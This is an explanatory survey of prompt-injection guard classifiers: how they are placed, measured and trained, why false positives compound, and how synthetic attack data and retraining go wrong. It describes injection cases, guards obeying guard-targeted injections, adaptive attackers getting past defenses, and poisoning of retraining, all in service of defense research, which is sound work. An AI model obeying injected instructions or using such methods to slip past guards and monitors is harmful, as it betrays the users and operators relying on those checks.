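# Can prompt-injection guard classifiers be made robust without too many false positives?

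## What is a prompt-injection guard, and what would count as fixing it?

Prompt injection is a security weakness of software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. An injection is text that makes such a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorize. A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that classifies text as an injection or as benign before it reaches the language model. Guards let some attacks through and block some harmless text, and a setting that reduces one error usually increases the other.

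The software developer Simon Willison popularized the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from an untrusted user ends up running as a database command. Applications that use language models can have a similar weakness. A program that summarizes documents, for instance, joins the developer's instruction to the document and sends both to the model as one stream of text, so the model may follow an instruction inside the document as if the developer had written it.

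### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a long-running series of blog posts, describes a harmless case. Someone had built a demonstration chatbot to answer questions about one of Willison's programs. For each question, the chatbot searched the program's documentation for related passages and sent them to a language model with the question. When a user asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. The search had returned a passage from the release notes as the closest match. That passage contained a sample command telling a model to play a witty gerbil, and the model followed the instruction.

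This was an indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in a document. Web pages, emails and tool outputs (the text that a calendar, a search engine or another program returns to the model) can also carry one. The injection would have been direct if the user had typed the gerbil line into a support chatbot that was supposed to discuss only the software. Nobody intended harm here, and a chatbot that can only talk can do little. An injection can do more harm to users of agents, which are language models that use tools to do things like send mail, move money or edit files.

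The gerbil line was also good documentation, which shows how hard labeling can be. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, define an injection as text in a tool output that asks the agent for something its user did not request. They exclude harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Under that rule, the right label depends on whom the text addresses and what the user wanted, and a guard that sees only the text may lack both pieces of information. *PIShield* (2025), which presents its own guard, acknowledges that the boundary between benign and malicious instructions is often ambiguous and that its guard may flag data that legitimately contains instructions.

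Jailbreaking is a different attack, which tries to defeat the model's safety training, typically so that it produces content its maker has prohibited. An injection subverts an application and need not break any safety rule, as *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, an email assistant is supposed to send emails, but not when an attacker asks it to. The two attacks overlap somewhat, and vendors often confuse them. Willison warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block lurid requests but let through a politely worded instruction to send company data elsewhere.

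*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing guards on 500 web pages containing injected instructions. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 1.4% of the pages, and GuardReasoner-VL flagged 0.2%. Both date from a period when developers designed guards mainly to catch jailbreaks.

### Where a guard sits

The simplest arrangement is to run the guard as a gateway in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies this setup, in which the guard receives one piece of text, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and the application blocks what the guard flags and forwards the rest. Either the application's developer or the company that hosts the model can run the gateway. Jacob and colleagues consider the host's task harder. A host also handles a vast amount of ordinary chat, where users have little reason to attack themselves, so nearly every alarm on that traffic is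 false.

In an agent, the guard more often sits between the tools and the model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes a guard that screens every tool output before the agent sees it. When the guard flags an output, the system either drops it or stops and asks a person, and Liu counts the user's task as blocked in both cases. Chen and colleagues place their guard beside the agent. Both receive the same web page at each step, and the agent proposes an action while the guard decides whether to permit it. If the guard refuses, the user can approve the action or end the task.

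A guard can also serve as a first filter that blocks nothing by itself. Kale and Vishwanath describe systems in which a fast guard screens everything and passes only suspicious items to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the whole conversation. A false alarm then adds some delay and computation, whereas at a gateway it blocks the user's request. A false-positive rate that is too high for a gateway can therefore be acceptable for a first filter.

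### Three kinds of guard

Most released guards are small encoder classifiers. An encoder is a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a final layer reduces that list to a single score between 0 and 1. Liu compares fifteen released guards, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and a series from the company ProtectAI. Most are encoders with roughly 70 to 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than the models they protect. These guards are convenient because a developer can put one in front of any model without retraining that model.

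Generative guards are language models that produce their verdict as text. In the simplest version, a developer shows a general-purpose model the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output is meant to push the assistant into actions beyond that request. Liu turns the reply into a score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. WebAgentGuard takes the user's instruction, the page's text and a screenshot, and writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. These guards can take into account the user's request, which partly determines what counts as an injection. They are also slow, at around a second per item by the estimate Kale and Vishwanath cite, although Chen and colleagues hide the delay by running the guard while the agent is still working out its next action.

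A probe reads the internal activity of the protected model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to diagnostic research that used probes to find out what information a frozen network's layers contained. Later work used probes for monitoring. Since the model computes its hidden states anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Only someone who hosts the model can read its hidden states, which limits who can use a probe.

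*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares five guards that use different signals from inside a model. PIShield reads the hidden state at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt. Another guard tracks whether the model's attention has moved away from the original instruction. The other three estimate, respectively, which role the model assigns to a passage, whether an agent has just encountered an injection in a tool result, and which concepts are active before the model starts to answer.

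None of the three kinds is best overall. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's banking, travel and office tasks, a 308-million-parameter classifier from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of injections while flagging 1% of benign outputs. At the same false-positive rate, two generative judges more than twenty times its size caught 57.4% and 55.3%, and several encoders caught under 10%.

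### Scores, thresholds and errors

A guard usually works by comparing its score with a threshold and flagging whatever scores higher. Four quantities describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the guard flags. The rest are misses.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks.
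- The base rate is the share of all incoming inputs that are attacks.

Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the FPR. A team can set the threshold without any attack examples. Kale and Vishwanath, for example, choose the score that flags 1% of an application's normal tool outputs.

Researchers often summarize a guard's performance by its AUROC, the chance that the guard scores a random attack above a random benign input. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking inputs from deciding whether to allow or block them under a limit on false positives, and argues that a guard can have acceptable overall metrics and still be unfit to deploy. On the mixed test set of *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a language-model judge had the best AUROC of the guards compared,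 but none of them caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% FPR.

The FPR also needs to be reported with the kind of benign text it was measured on, because it varies with the text. One ProtectAI model flags 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's data and 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. This is an effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a guard was trained on and the data it is used on. A related failure is over-defense, which is flagging benign text because it superficially resembles an attack. Researchers usually test for it with benign look-alikes, harmless inputs that have the vocabulary or form of an attack.

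Precision is the most misleading of the four numbers, because it depends on how many attacks the tester chose to include. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a small encoder caught 533 of 811 attacks, a recall of 65.7%, and raised 24 false alarms, which gives a precision of 95.7%. The reported accuracy of 75.4% implies that the test included only about 417 benign prompts, so the FPR was nearly 6%. With the same recall and FPR, the guard's precision would be about 1% in traffic with one attack per thousand inputs.

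### What rare attacks do to precision

The reason is simple arithmetic. Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR. Then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

Suppose 1,000,000 inputs arrive and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, which makes 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign inputs. A guard with 95% recall raises 950 true alarms. If its FPR is 1%, it also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 999, but still only about 49% of alarms are real. The last column of the table applies the same error rates to an agent that checks its inputs 50 times per task.

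| FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Clean 50-check tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% | about 39% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% | about 5% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% | about 0.5% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. A guard that caught all 1,000 attacks at a 1% FPR would still have a precision of only 9%, because it would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 benign inputs.

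Shire and Kim ran this calculation for two encoders they had trained. With nine benign inputs for every attack, the better encoder had a precision of 0.893 and the other 0.813. With 999 benign inputs per attack, precision fell to 0.070 and 0.038. Both encoders had scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and recall, on a test set where slightly more than half the inputs were attacks.

The one-in-a-thousand base rate is an assumption, and real rates will vary by product, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Jacob and colleagues conclude from it that a deployable guard needs an extremely low FPR. Lowering the FPR means missing more attacks. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, their own guard detected 65.3% of the attacks in their benchmark, and Meta's earlier PromptGuard detected 9.4%. The 95% recall in the worked example is generous compared with these results.

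### What repeated checks do to a task

False positives accumulate when a guard checks many tool outputs during a task. If each check has a false-positive rate (FPR) of F and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − F)^n. With 50 checks per task, a 1% FPR interrupts about 39% of benign tasks, and a 0.1% FPR interrupts about 5%.

Liu's measurements provide a check on the assumption that a guard's errors are independent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, which gave 339 harmless outputs, or about 3.5 per task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs. If its errors were independent and every task had the average number of outputs, it would have blocked about 70% of the tasks, but it blocked 59.8%. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs (31.9%) but blocked fewer tasks (53.6%).

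The measured figures are probably lower than the formula predicts because tasks differ in length and false alarms tend to cluster. A guard that reacts to a certain format will flag it several times within one task, but those flags block only that one task. The formula is more accurate at low error rates. ProtectAI's first model flagged 3.5% of outputs and blocked 12.4% of tasks, where independence predicts about 12%. For a long task, the 39% is therefore a rough estimate, likely too high if the guard's errors cluster. Even a guard with strongly clustered errors would need an error rate far below 1% per check before users stopped noticing it.

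### Missing an attack and obeying one

A guard can fail on an attack in two ways. It can miss the attack, which means it treats the text as data, as it should, but scores it too low, or it can obey the attack, which means it treats the text as an instruction and changes its verdict. Text written to make a guard obey it is a guard-targeted injection.

Any guard can miss an injection. A guard can obey one only if it follows instructions, so that risk falls mainly on generative guards, which are language models reading hostile text and share the weakness they are supposed to detect. An encoder classifier outputs a number and doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker who fools it with suitable wording causes a miss. A probe doesn't follow instructions either, because it only computes a weighted sum of a model's hidden states, but that model may be obeying the injection when the probe reads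 them.

The two failures need different fixes. More training examples or a lower threshold may reduce misses, but neither reliably helps if the attacker's text can control the guard's verdict, because the score then reflects what the attacker asked for.

An attack that gets past the guard may still fail, because the protected model may ignore the injected instruction. Shire and Kim deliberately count an attack as successful once the guard lets it pass, regardless of what the model does next. In the agent runs that Kale and Vishwanath collected, with one standard attack format and six models, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs. A product can therefore improve its guard's miss rate without changing the rate of actual harm, or the reverse.

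### Three meanings of "eliminated"

A claim that a guard has eliminated prompt injection may mean that it made no errors on a fixed test. The larger WebAgentGuard model came close, flagging 492 of 500 injected pages and none of 500 benign ones. But no false alarms on 500 benign pages is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate (FPR) of up to about 0.6%. If one input in a thousand were an attack, an FPR of 0.6% would mean that about six alarms in seven were false. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 benign inputs without a single false alarm. The test inputs also have to resemble the ones the guard will meet in use, and WebAgentGuard's test pages came from the same synthetic process as its training pages. The Horizon-Labs classifier caught 100% of the injections in one of Liu's agent benchmarks at a 1% FPR, but only 37.7% at the same FPR on BIPIA, a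 benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

A stronger claim is that the guard's error rates stay bounded against adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to the guard's behavior. For every attacker within given limits on attempts and knowledge of the guard, the guard must miss at most a certain share of attacks and flag at most a certain share of a specified stream of benign traffic. The claim needs both bounds because a guard could trivially meet the first by flagging everything or the second by flagging nothing.

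Repeated attempts alone make this standard much harder to meet. An attacker with 50 independent tries has about a 39% chance of getting at least one past a guard with 99% recall, and about a 92% chance against a guard with 95% recall. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Liu therefore treats all the detection rates in that study, which come from fixed attacks, as upper bounds. Willison relays a study in which adaptive attackers got past all twelve defenses they tried, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

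The strongest claim would be a proof, either that no input of a defined class gets past a particular guard or that no guard of a defined class can succeed. Either proof would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do. But it would hold only under its assumptions about what counts as an injection, what the guard can see and what the attacker can do. The gerbil case suggests that what counts as an injection is the hardest of these to define, because the same sentence was documentation for a human reader and an instruction for the model.

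## How are guards trained, and where do their attack examples come from?

A guard learns what counts as an injection from labeled examples, and developers have trouble finding enough of them. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a small guard they built at the Brazilian company Quickium. They note that labeled attacks from real use are scarce and that many collections have non-commercial licenses. When they dropped the restrictively licensed collections from their training data, the guard's F1 fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. Developers now commonly make up for the shortage by having language models write the attacks.

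### The common pipeline

Most recent training methods are variations on one loop:

1. **Collect seed attacks.** The developer gathers known attacks from public datasets, security contests and internal logs, removes duplicates, and sets some aside for testing.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model rewrites the seeds or writes new attacks that resemble them.
3. **Add benign text.** The guard also needs harmless examples. They should match the attacks in subject, length and format, or the guard may learn to separate the two by something irrelevant.
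4. **Check the labels.** A second language model, the judge, labels each generated text. The developer discards texts whose intended label the judge disputes.
5. **Fine-tune.** The developer trains an existing model further on the labeled examples, which adjusts its parameters until its verdicts mostly match the labels.
6. **Mine errors.** The developer runs the guard on new examples and collects the ones it gets wrong.
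7. **Retrain.** The errors go into the training data, or become the seeds for another round of generation.

Developers differ most in what they start with. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, starts with about 4,500 known attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, starts with none and uses language models to generate examples from its own definitions of 185 kinds of risk. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) starts with harmless queries from an application at JPMorgan Chase and a written definition of what the bank wanted to block.

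Chen, Cao and colleagues created the attack examples for WebAgentGuard by taking instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks for language models, and inserting them at random places in web pages that GPT-5 had written. Most of these instructions would be harmless coming from a user, and count as injections only because they appear in a web page and ask for something the user did not request.

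### Two opposite meanings of "hard negative"

Papers on guard training often recommend "hard negatives", but they use the term in two opposite ways. In machine learning, a negative is usually an example without the property the classifier looks for, and a hard negative is one the classifier tends to get wrong. For a guard, that is a benign input that looks like an attack, which is how Li and colleagues and Neves and colleagues use the term. Chen, Aranda and colleagues use it for a false negative, an attack that the guard let through. They call false positives "hard positives", which are close to the other two teams' hard negatives.

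Training on missed attacks teaches a guard to flag more, while training on benign look-alikes teaches it to flag less. A developer who follows a paper's advice to "add hard negatives" could therefore add the wrong kind and make the problem worse.

### Retraining on missed attacks

HASTE is the most literal version of the loop. Chen, Aranda and colleagues divide it into six stages:

- **Collection.** They split the 4,500 known attacks into 3,500 for the loop and 1,000 for a final test that the loop never touches.
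- **Generation.** GPT-4o reads five seeds at a time and writes a new attack.
- **Evaluation.** A target model answers the new attack, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how malicious the answer is.
- **Refinement.** Optional tools reword or reformat the attack. In those runs the same tools also alter the benign text, so that the guard can't learn to treat strange formatting as a sign of an attack.
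- **Data preparation.** They add an equal number of benign prompts from a pool of about 40,000.
- **Training and benchmarking.** They run the guard, an encoder from ProtectAI, and collect its errors for the next round. They retrain it after the fifth and tenth rounds.

The first experiment left the guard unchanged to see how evasive the attacks would become. The guard's accuracy on the first batch was 95.91%. With missed attacks as the only seeds and rewording switched on, accuracy fell to 37.00% after one round and 31.76% after ten. That is a drop of 64 percentage points, or two thirds of the original figure, although the abstract calls it a reduction of about 64%. Missed attacks may not account for the whole drop. If half of each test batch was benign, as the data preparation stage implies, accuracy could fall to 31.76% only if the guard also flagged more than a third of the benign text.

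Retraining recovered most of the loss, but mining the attacks the guard had missed contributed little to the recovery. The original guard scored 82.12% accuracy on the final test. Ten rounds of mining and rewording raised this to 94.24%, while ten rounds of rewording ordinary seeds, without mining, raised it to 94.14%, a difference of about one prompt in a thousand. Chen, Aranda and colleagues argue that mining halves the number of rounds needed. That holds against their simplest baseline, which reached 81.06% after five rounds and 92.80% after ten, but rewording alone had already reached 93.94% after five. They suspect that their final test is too easy to show the benefit of the harder attacks, which is possible, but the benefit is still a conjecture.

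Surprisingly, the method was designed to find missed attacks but mainly reduced false alarms. The original guard already caught 93% to 98% of each kind of attack in the final test, but it flagged 29.6% of the benign prompts. In a version that mixed missed attacks with ordinary seeds, five rounds cut that false-positive rate (FPR) to 9.7% and raised recall by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the kind of attack. At that FPR, the guard would still block about one harmless prompt in ten. The experiments don't isolate the cause of the improvement, and a version with no mining, trained on altered attacks and altered benign text, gained nearly as much.

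### Writing attacks and benign text in pairs

Li and colleagues designed their training data to reduce false alarms. They gave 74 open language models the definition of each risk and had every model write pairs of texts, one risky and one benign, with the same surface features. A guard can't separate such a pair by vocabulary, so it has to learn some other difference. Using many models is meant to vary both the writing style and the attacks.

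In a second round, the team used attacks from the first as examples for further pairs. They kept about 1,000 texts per kind of risk and balanced them so that no single model dominated. They then translated the collection from English into 132 other languages. They removed near-duplicates within the attacks and within the benign texts, but not across the two groups, because an attack and a nearly identical benign text make the most useful pair. The finished set for user inputs has about 935,000 texts. A little over half are benign, and about 106,000 have the injection and jailbreaking label. The rest cover other risks, such as requests for malicious code.

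The team checked the labels twice. First, a model labeled every text, and the team discarded those where its label contradicted the intended one. After translation, a larger model from the same family labeled the remaining texts again, and the team discarded any new mismatches.

The largest guard trained on this data, with 9 billion parameters, has a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 98.6% on the team's own test of user inputs. On a test assembled from five public agent-security benchmarks, precision falls to 85.8% and recall to 97.6%. The reported counts imply that the FPR rises from about 4% on the first test to about 33% on the second. The drop in precision understates this rise because only a third of the second test is benign. Those benign texts are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic because they come from security benchmarks, but pairing still did not prevent false alarms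 on text from other sources. Li and colleagues warn that their own tests may overstate the guard's performance, since one team built the risk definitions, the training data and two of the three tests.

### Making synthetic attacks resemble real queries

If all the attacks in a training set are synthetic and all the benign examples are real, a guard can get a perfect training score by recognizing machine-written text. It would then miss attacks written by people. Lakara and colleagues had 500 real, harmless queries and 500 generated attacks, and designed Fence to make the two harder to tell apart.

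Fence borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. In Fence, both are language models. The generator writes attacks that fit the bank's definition. The discriminator gets a real query and a synthetic one, decides which is which, and explains its choice. A third model, the optimizer, uses those explanations to revise the generator's instructions so that the next batch is harder to tell from real queries. The loop stops when revisions no longer help or after a fixed number of rounds.

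The discriminator judges only whether a text is real, not whether it is an attack. Lakara and colleagues tried improving its instructions along with the generator's, and within one revision it started looking for harmful content. That shortcut works perfectly on this data, since every synthetic text is an attack and every real one is harmless, but it gives the generator no feedback on how to sound more natural. The team therefore kept the discriminator frozen.

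The test set contained 581 real queries that people had labeled, 467 safe and 114 unsafe. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the Fence data reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.92. The same model trained on attacks from a single pass of the generator reached 0.86, and GPT-5.2 with a written prompt reached 0.73. Because the test set contained no synthetic text, the trained model can't have reached its score by detecting machine-written text.

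Accuracy rose modestly over single-pass data, from 0.92 to 0.95, or about 17 more queries classified correctly. The result comes from one application, a search engine for financial reports. The bank's definition of an attack can also include requests that other companies would permit, such as asking a banking chatbot for code. This partly explains GPT-5.2's low score, because a general model has to get the bank's rules from its prompt. Lakara and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not capture the variety of real inputs and that nobody has tested the method outside the bank.

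### Rewarding the right verdict

WebAgentGuard writes an analysis before its verdict, so Chen, Cao and colleagues had to teach it to reason as well as to classify. They had GPT-5 produce 20 pages on each of 164 topics in a range of visual styles, and checked a sample of five pages per topic. GPT-5 then wrote a user request for each page and, for the first stage of training, an analysis that led to the known label. They discarded analyses that revealed the label early or reached the wrong verdict, which left 1,921 examples for fine-tuning.

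The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The guard wrote five analyses for each of 3,454 further examples. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if it had the required format and ended in the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the five analyses by giving each a weight of (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all five rewards. Training makes analyses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

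Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, the first stage. On VPI-Bench, an outside collection of attacks on web agents, fine-tuning raised the larger model's recall from 42.2% to 84.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.6%. The smaller model gained only one point from reinforcement learning and lost one point of accuracy on the team's own test. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning didn't improve the larger model, because the untrained model rarely produced the required format and so had no rewards to learn from. VPI-Bench contains no benign pages, so it can't measure false alarms, which could have increased as well.

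The reward also depends only on the format and the verdict, not on the analysis. In both of the failures that Chen, Cao and colleagues examine, the guard identified the injected instruction early in its analysis but later failed to account for it and classified the page as safe.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The methods described so far train on a fixed collection of attacks or update it between rounds. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes the attacker part of the training objective. Its detector is a language model that is given a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and instructed to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has kept the model from following that instruction, and the system flags the text as an injection.

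Although a guard that follows an attack's instructions is usually a concern, this detector is supposed to follow them because doing so reveals the attack. The team therefore trains it to follow such instructions more readily. To get through, an attacker needs text that the detector ignores but the protected model follows.

Let g be the detector. Write K(x) for the detector's loss on the key after reading text x, which is small when it repeats the key and large when it doesn't. Write A(x) for the protected model's loss on the attacker's desired output, which is small when the attack works. Training solves

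min over g of { average over attacks of [ max over x′ of ( −K(x′) − αA(x′) ) ] + β × average over clean x of K(x) }.

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who searches in each attack for the text x′ that makes both losses small, so that the detector repeats the key and the protected model obeys. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the detector so that K is large on those attacks, which reduces misses, and small on clean text, which reduces false alarms. The constants α and β weight the terms, and the team sets both to 1.

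Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Liu, Jia and colleagues alternate between the two moves for three rounds. To save computation, they let the simulated attacker change only one short passage, which all the attacks in a round share. The whole process takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

The detector missed at most 7% of attacks from earlier research in any test, and it flagged about one of 700 clean texts. With so few false positives in a sample of that size, the true FPR could be as high as about 0.7% (at 95% confidence). The team then tried three adaptive attacks, the strongest of which had full access to the detector except for the key. The detector missed 6% or less of the strongest attack's attempts on six of seven tasks. A version trained without the simulated attacker missed between 16% and 43% on the same six, so the minimax training clearly helped against the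 attacks they tried.

The method does not work with every guard, though. When the team put an ordinary yes-or-no classifier through the same game, it flagged between 30% and 72% of clean text, depending on the task. The method also depends on how easily injections fool the underlying model. A detector built from a model that its makers had hardened against injection missed 99% of adaptive attacks.

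Liu, Jia and colleagues admit two limits. First, the detector missed 87% of the strongest attacks on the seventh task, where the application had to judge whether a text was positive or negative and the attacker's goal was a task of the same type. Such an attacker can change the answer with misleading data alone, and the detector detects only instructions. Second, the detector may flag text that legitimately contains instructions, for example when a chatbot user pastes in data along with directions for handling it. The clean texts in the tests were mostly short items from standard language datasets, such as text messages and sentences from film reviews, so the low FPR is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on documents full of instructions.

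### What generated data can get wrong

A large collection of attacks may contain only a few distinct ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November 2026 experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. It involved agents that resist attacks themselves, without a separate guard. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

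They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The eight-task gap could be due to chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups they tried.

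The researchers attribute this to attack tools reusing a successful trick in new wording. Both tools have checks meant to enforce variety, but these measure differences in wording, so trivial edits can satisfy them. The researchers' own system sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the tool for finding a new technique. In their tests, attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

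Guards probably have the same problem, since developers train them on attacks from similar tools, but the experiment doesn't show this directly. HASTE's attacks became only slightly more evasive after the first round, and Chen, Aranda and colleagues suggest that later variants were increasingly redundant in the runs that only altered ordinary seeds. Li and colleagues found that nearly doubling their data, from about 485,000 texts to 935,000, raised their largest guard's F1 on outside data only from 90.2 to 91.3. Neves and colleagues report that, during development, new sources of attacks helped more than longer training or stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its examples. Their evidence is limited, because their two main tests had only 50 and 200 items.

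Wrong labels are another problem. In HASTE's first batch, the judge gave 65% of the generated attacks the lowest score, which means the target model's answer was harmless. Some of those were failed attacks, and others may not have been attacks. Chen, Aranda and colleagues give the cutoff for keeping a text as 2 in one place and 1 in another. If the cutoff was 1 and texts at the cutoff passed, the judge removed nothing. The judge was also a model built to recognize jailbreaks, so it looked for malicious answers. A polite instruction to forward a document might produce an answer that looks innocent, and a strict cutoff would remove it even though it is the kind of injection a guard most needs in its training data.

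Checking labels with several models reduces obvious mistakes, but it can also remove too many ambiguous texts. When two models disagree about a text, it is often because the text is ambiguous. The filter discards these texts, so the guard trains mostly on clear cases. The test data in the SingGuard-NSFA project has a related weakness, because two of the seven models that voted on its labels also filtered the training data. Any mistake those two share can enter both sets, and the guard is then marked correct for repeating it on the test.

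Generated benign text can also be too easy to classify. WebAgentGuard's larger model raised no false alarms on the pages GPT-5 wrote. When Chen, Cao and colleagues tested it on popular real websites, with and without deceptive pop-ups, its precision was 91.3% and its recall 90.2%, which implies an FPR of about 8%. Real pages have advertisements, cookie notices and sign-up prompts that contain instructions for the reader, and synthetic pages may have too few of them.

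### A release gate for retrained guards

Retraining a guard can reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so every new version needs to pass a fixed test for both false positives and missed attacks before it replaces the old one. The team first chooses a maximum false-positive rate, say 1% or 0.1%, and uses benign traffic to set the new guard's threshold within that limit. The team then measures recall at that threshold on attacks that the training loop has never used. The new version passes only if recall does not fall, either overall or for any family of attacks.

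The order of these steps matters because if the team compares recall first, at whatever threshold training produced, a guard can pass just by flagging more inputs, benign ones included. The table shows how several guards changed after retraining, at their default thresholds, with FPRs calculated from the published results.

| Retrained guard | Change in recall | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|
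| HASTE, plain variants of seeds, five rounds | −1.6 to +5.1 points | 29.6% | 36.5% |
| HASTE, seeds mixed with missed attacks, five rounds | +0.4 to +6.2 points | 29.6% | 9.7% |
| The same mixed version, on altered test text | −10.2 to −4.1 points | 72.4% | 9.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 with SingGuard-NSFA training data | +41.6 points | about 2% | about 23% |

None of them would meet a 1% limit on false positives. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but also lower recall, and we can't tell from these results how much recall would be lost. The last row shows why a combined score such as F1 is a poor test for accepting a guard. Li and colleagues added small classifiers to Llama Guard 3, an existing guard from Meta, and trained them on their own data. F1 rose by 17.6 points, as they report, but the share of benign text that the guard flagged also rose about tenfold.

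Recall needs to be checked separately for each attack family because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. In one version of GuardNet, Neves and colleagues cut the training data to equal numbers of attacks and benign texts. Precision rose by 0.034, but recall fell by 0.41, and the guard became much worse at detecting subtle attacks. It still caught every jailbreak in their test, so it would have passed a check based only on precision and jailbreak recall.

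The gate also needs enough attacks and benign inputs to detect a change. A recall of 90% measured on 500 attacks has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 points, and for a family of 100 attacks the margin is about 6 points. Running the old and new guards on the same attacks and counting those that only one catches reveals smaller changes. The attacks should also come from several sources, or the gate will lack the same kinds of attack as the training data.

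*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can poison automated retraining so that a guard begins to flag harmless text. This is another reason to draw the gate's benign inputs from outside the training pipeline.

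## Why do guards flag harmless text?

Guards flag harmless text largely because they learn which words and layouts go with attacks in their training data, and harmless text can contain them too. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A classifier scores well by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, and it fails on inputs where the feature no longer does.

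Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. *Sure! Here’s a Short and Concise Title for Your Paper* (Dingfelder and Rieß, 2026) examined a benchmark in which 98.5% of the texts from Claude models contained simple giveaways, such as a chatbot's line introducing the abstract. Detectors trained on those texts learned to detect the giveaways.

For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts, and the word "ignore" appears in 900 of the attacks and 20 of the benign texts. A guard that flags every text containing "ignore" would have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate (FPR) on similar data. Now suppose a software company uses this guard at its help desk, where 30% of harmless messages ask how to ignore a warning or a file, and only half of the attacks contain the word. With the same rule, the guard's FPR rises to 30% and its recall falls to 50%.

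Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the condition for this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let φ(x) be a surface feature of a text x, such as a word or its position, and let z be the label. They expect a model to rely on the surface feature when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

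In correctly labeled data, no surface feature can predict the label better than intent does, because intent determines the label. But if a surface feature predicts the label almost as well and is easier for the network to detect, training will tend to make the network rely on it instead.

### NotInject, a test made of harmless sentences

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tests for this problem with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks.

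To find the words, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of known injections and again in a collection of ordinary requests. They then subtracted one rank from the other:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one. A large positive difference means that the word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that had little to do with attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which left 113 trigger words.

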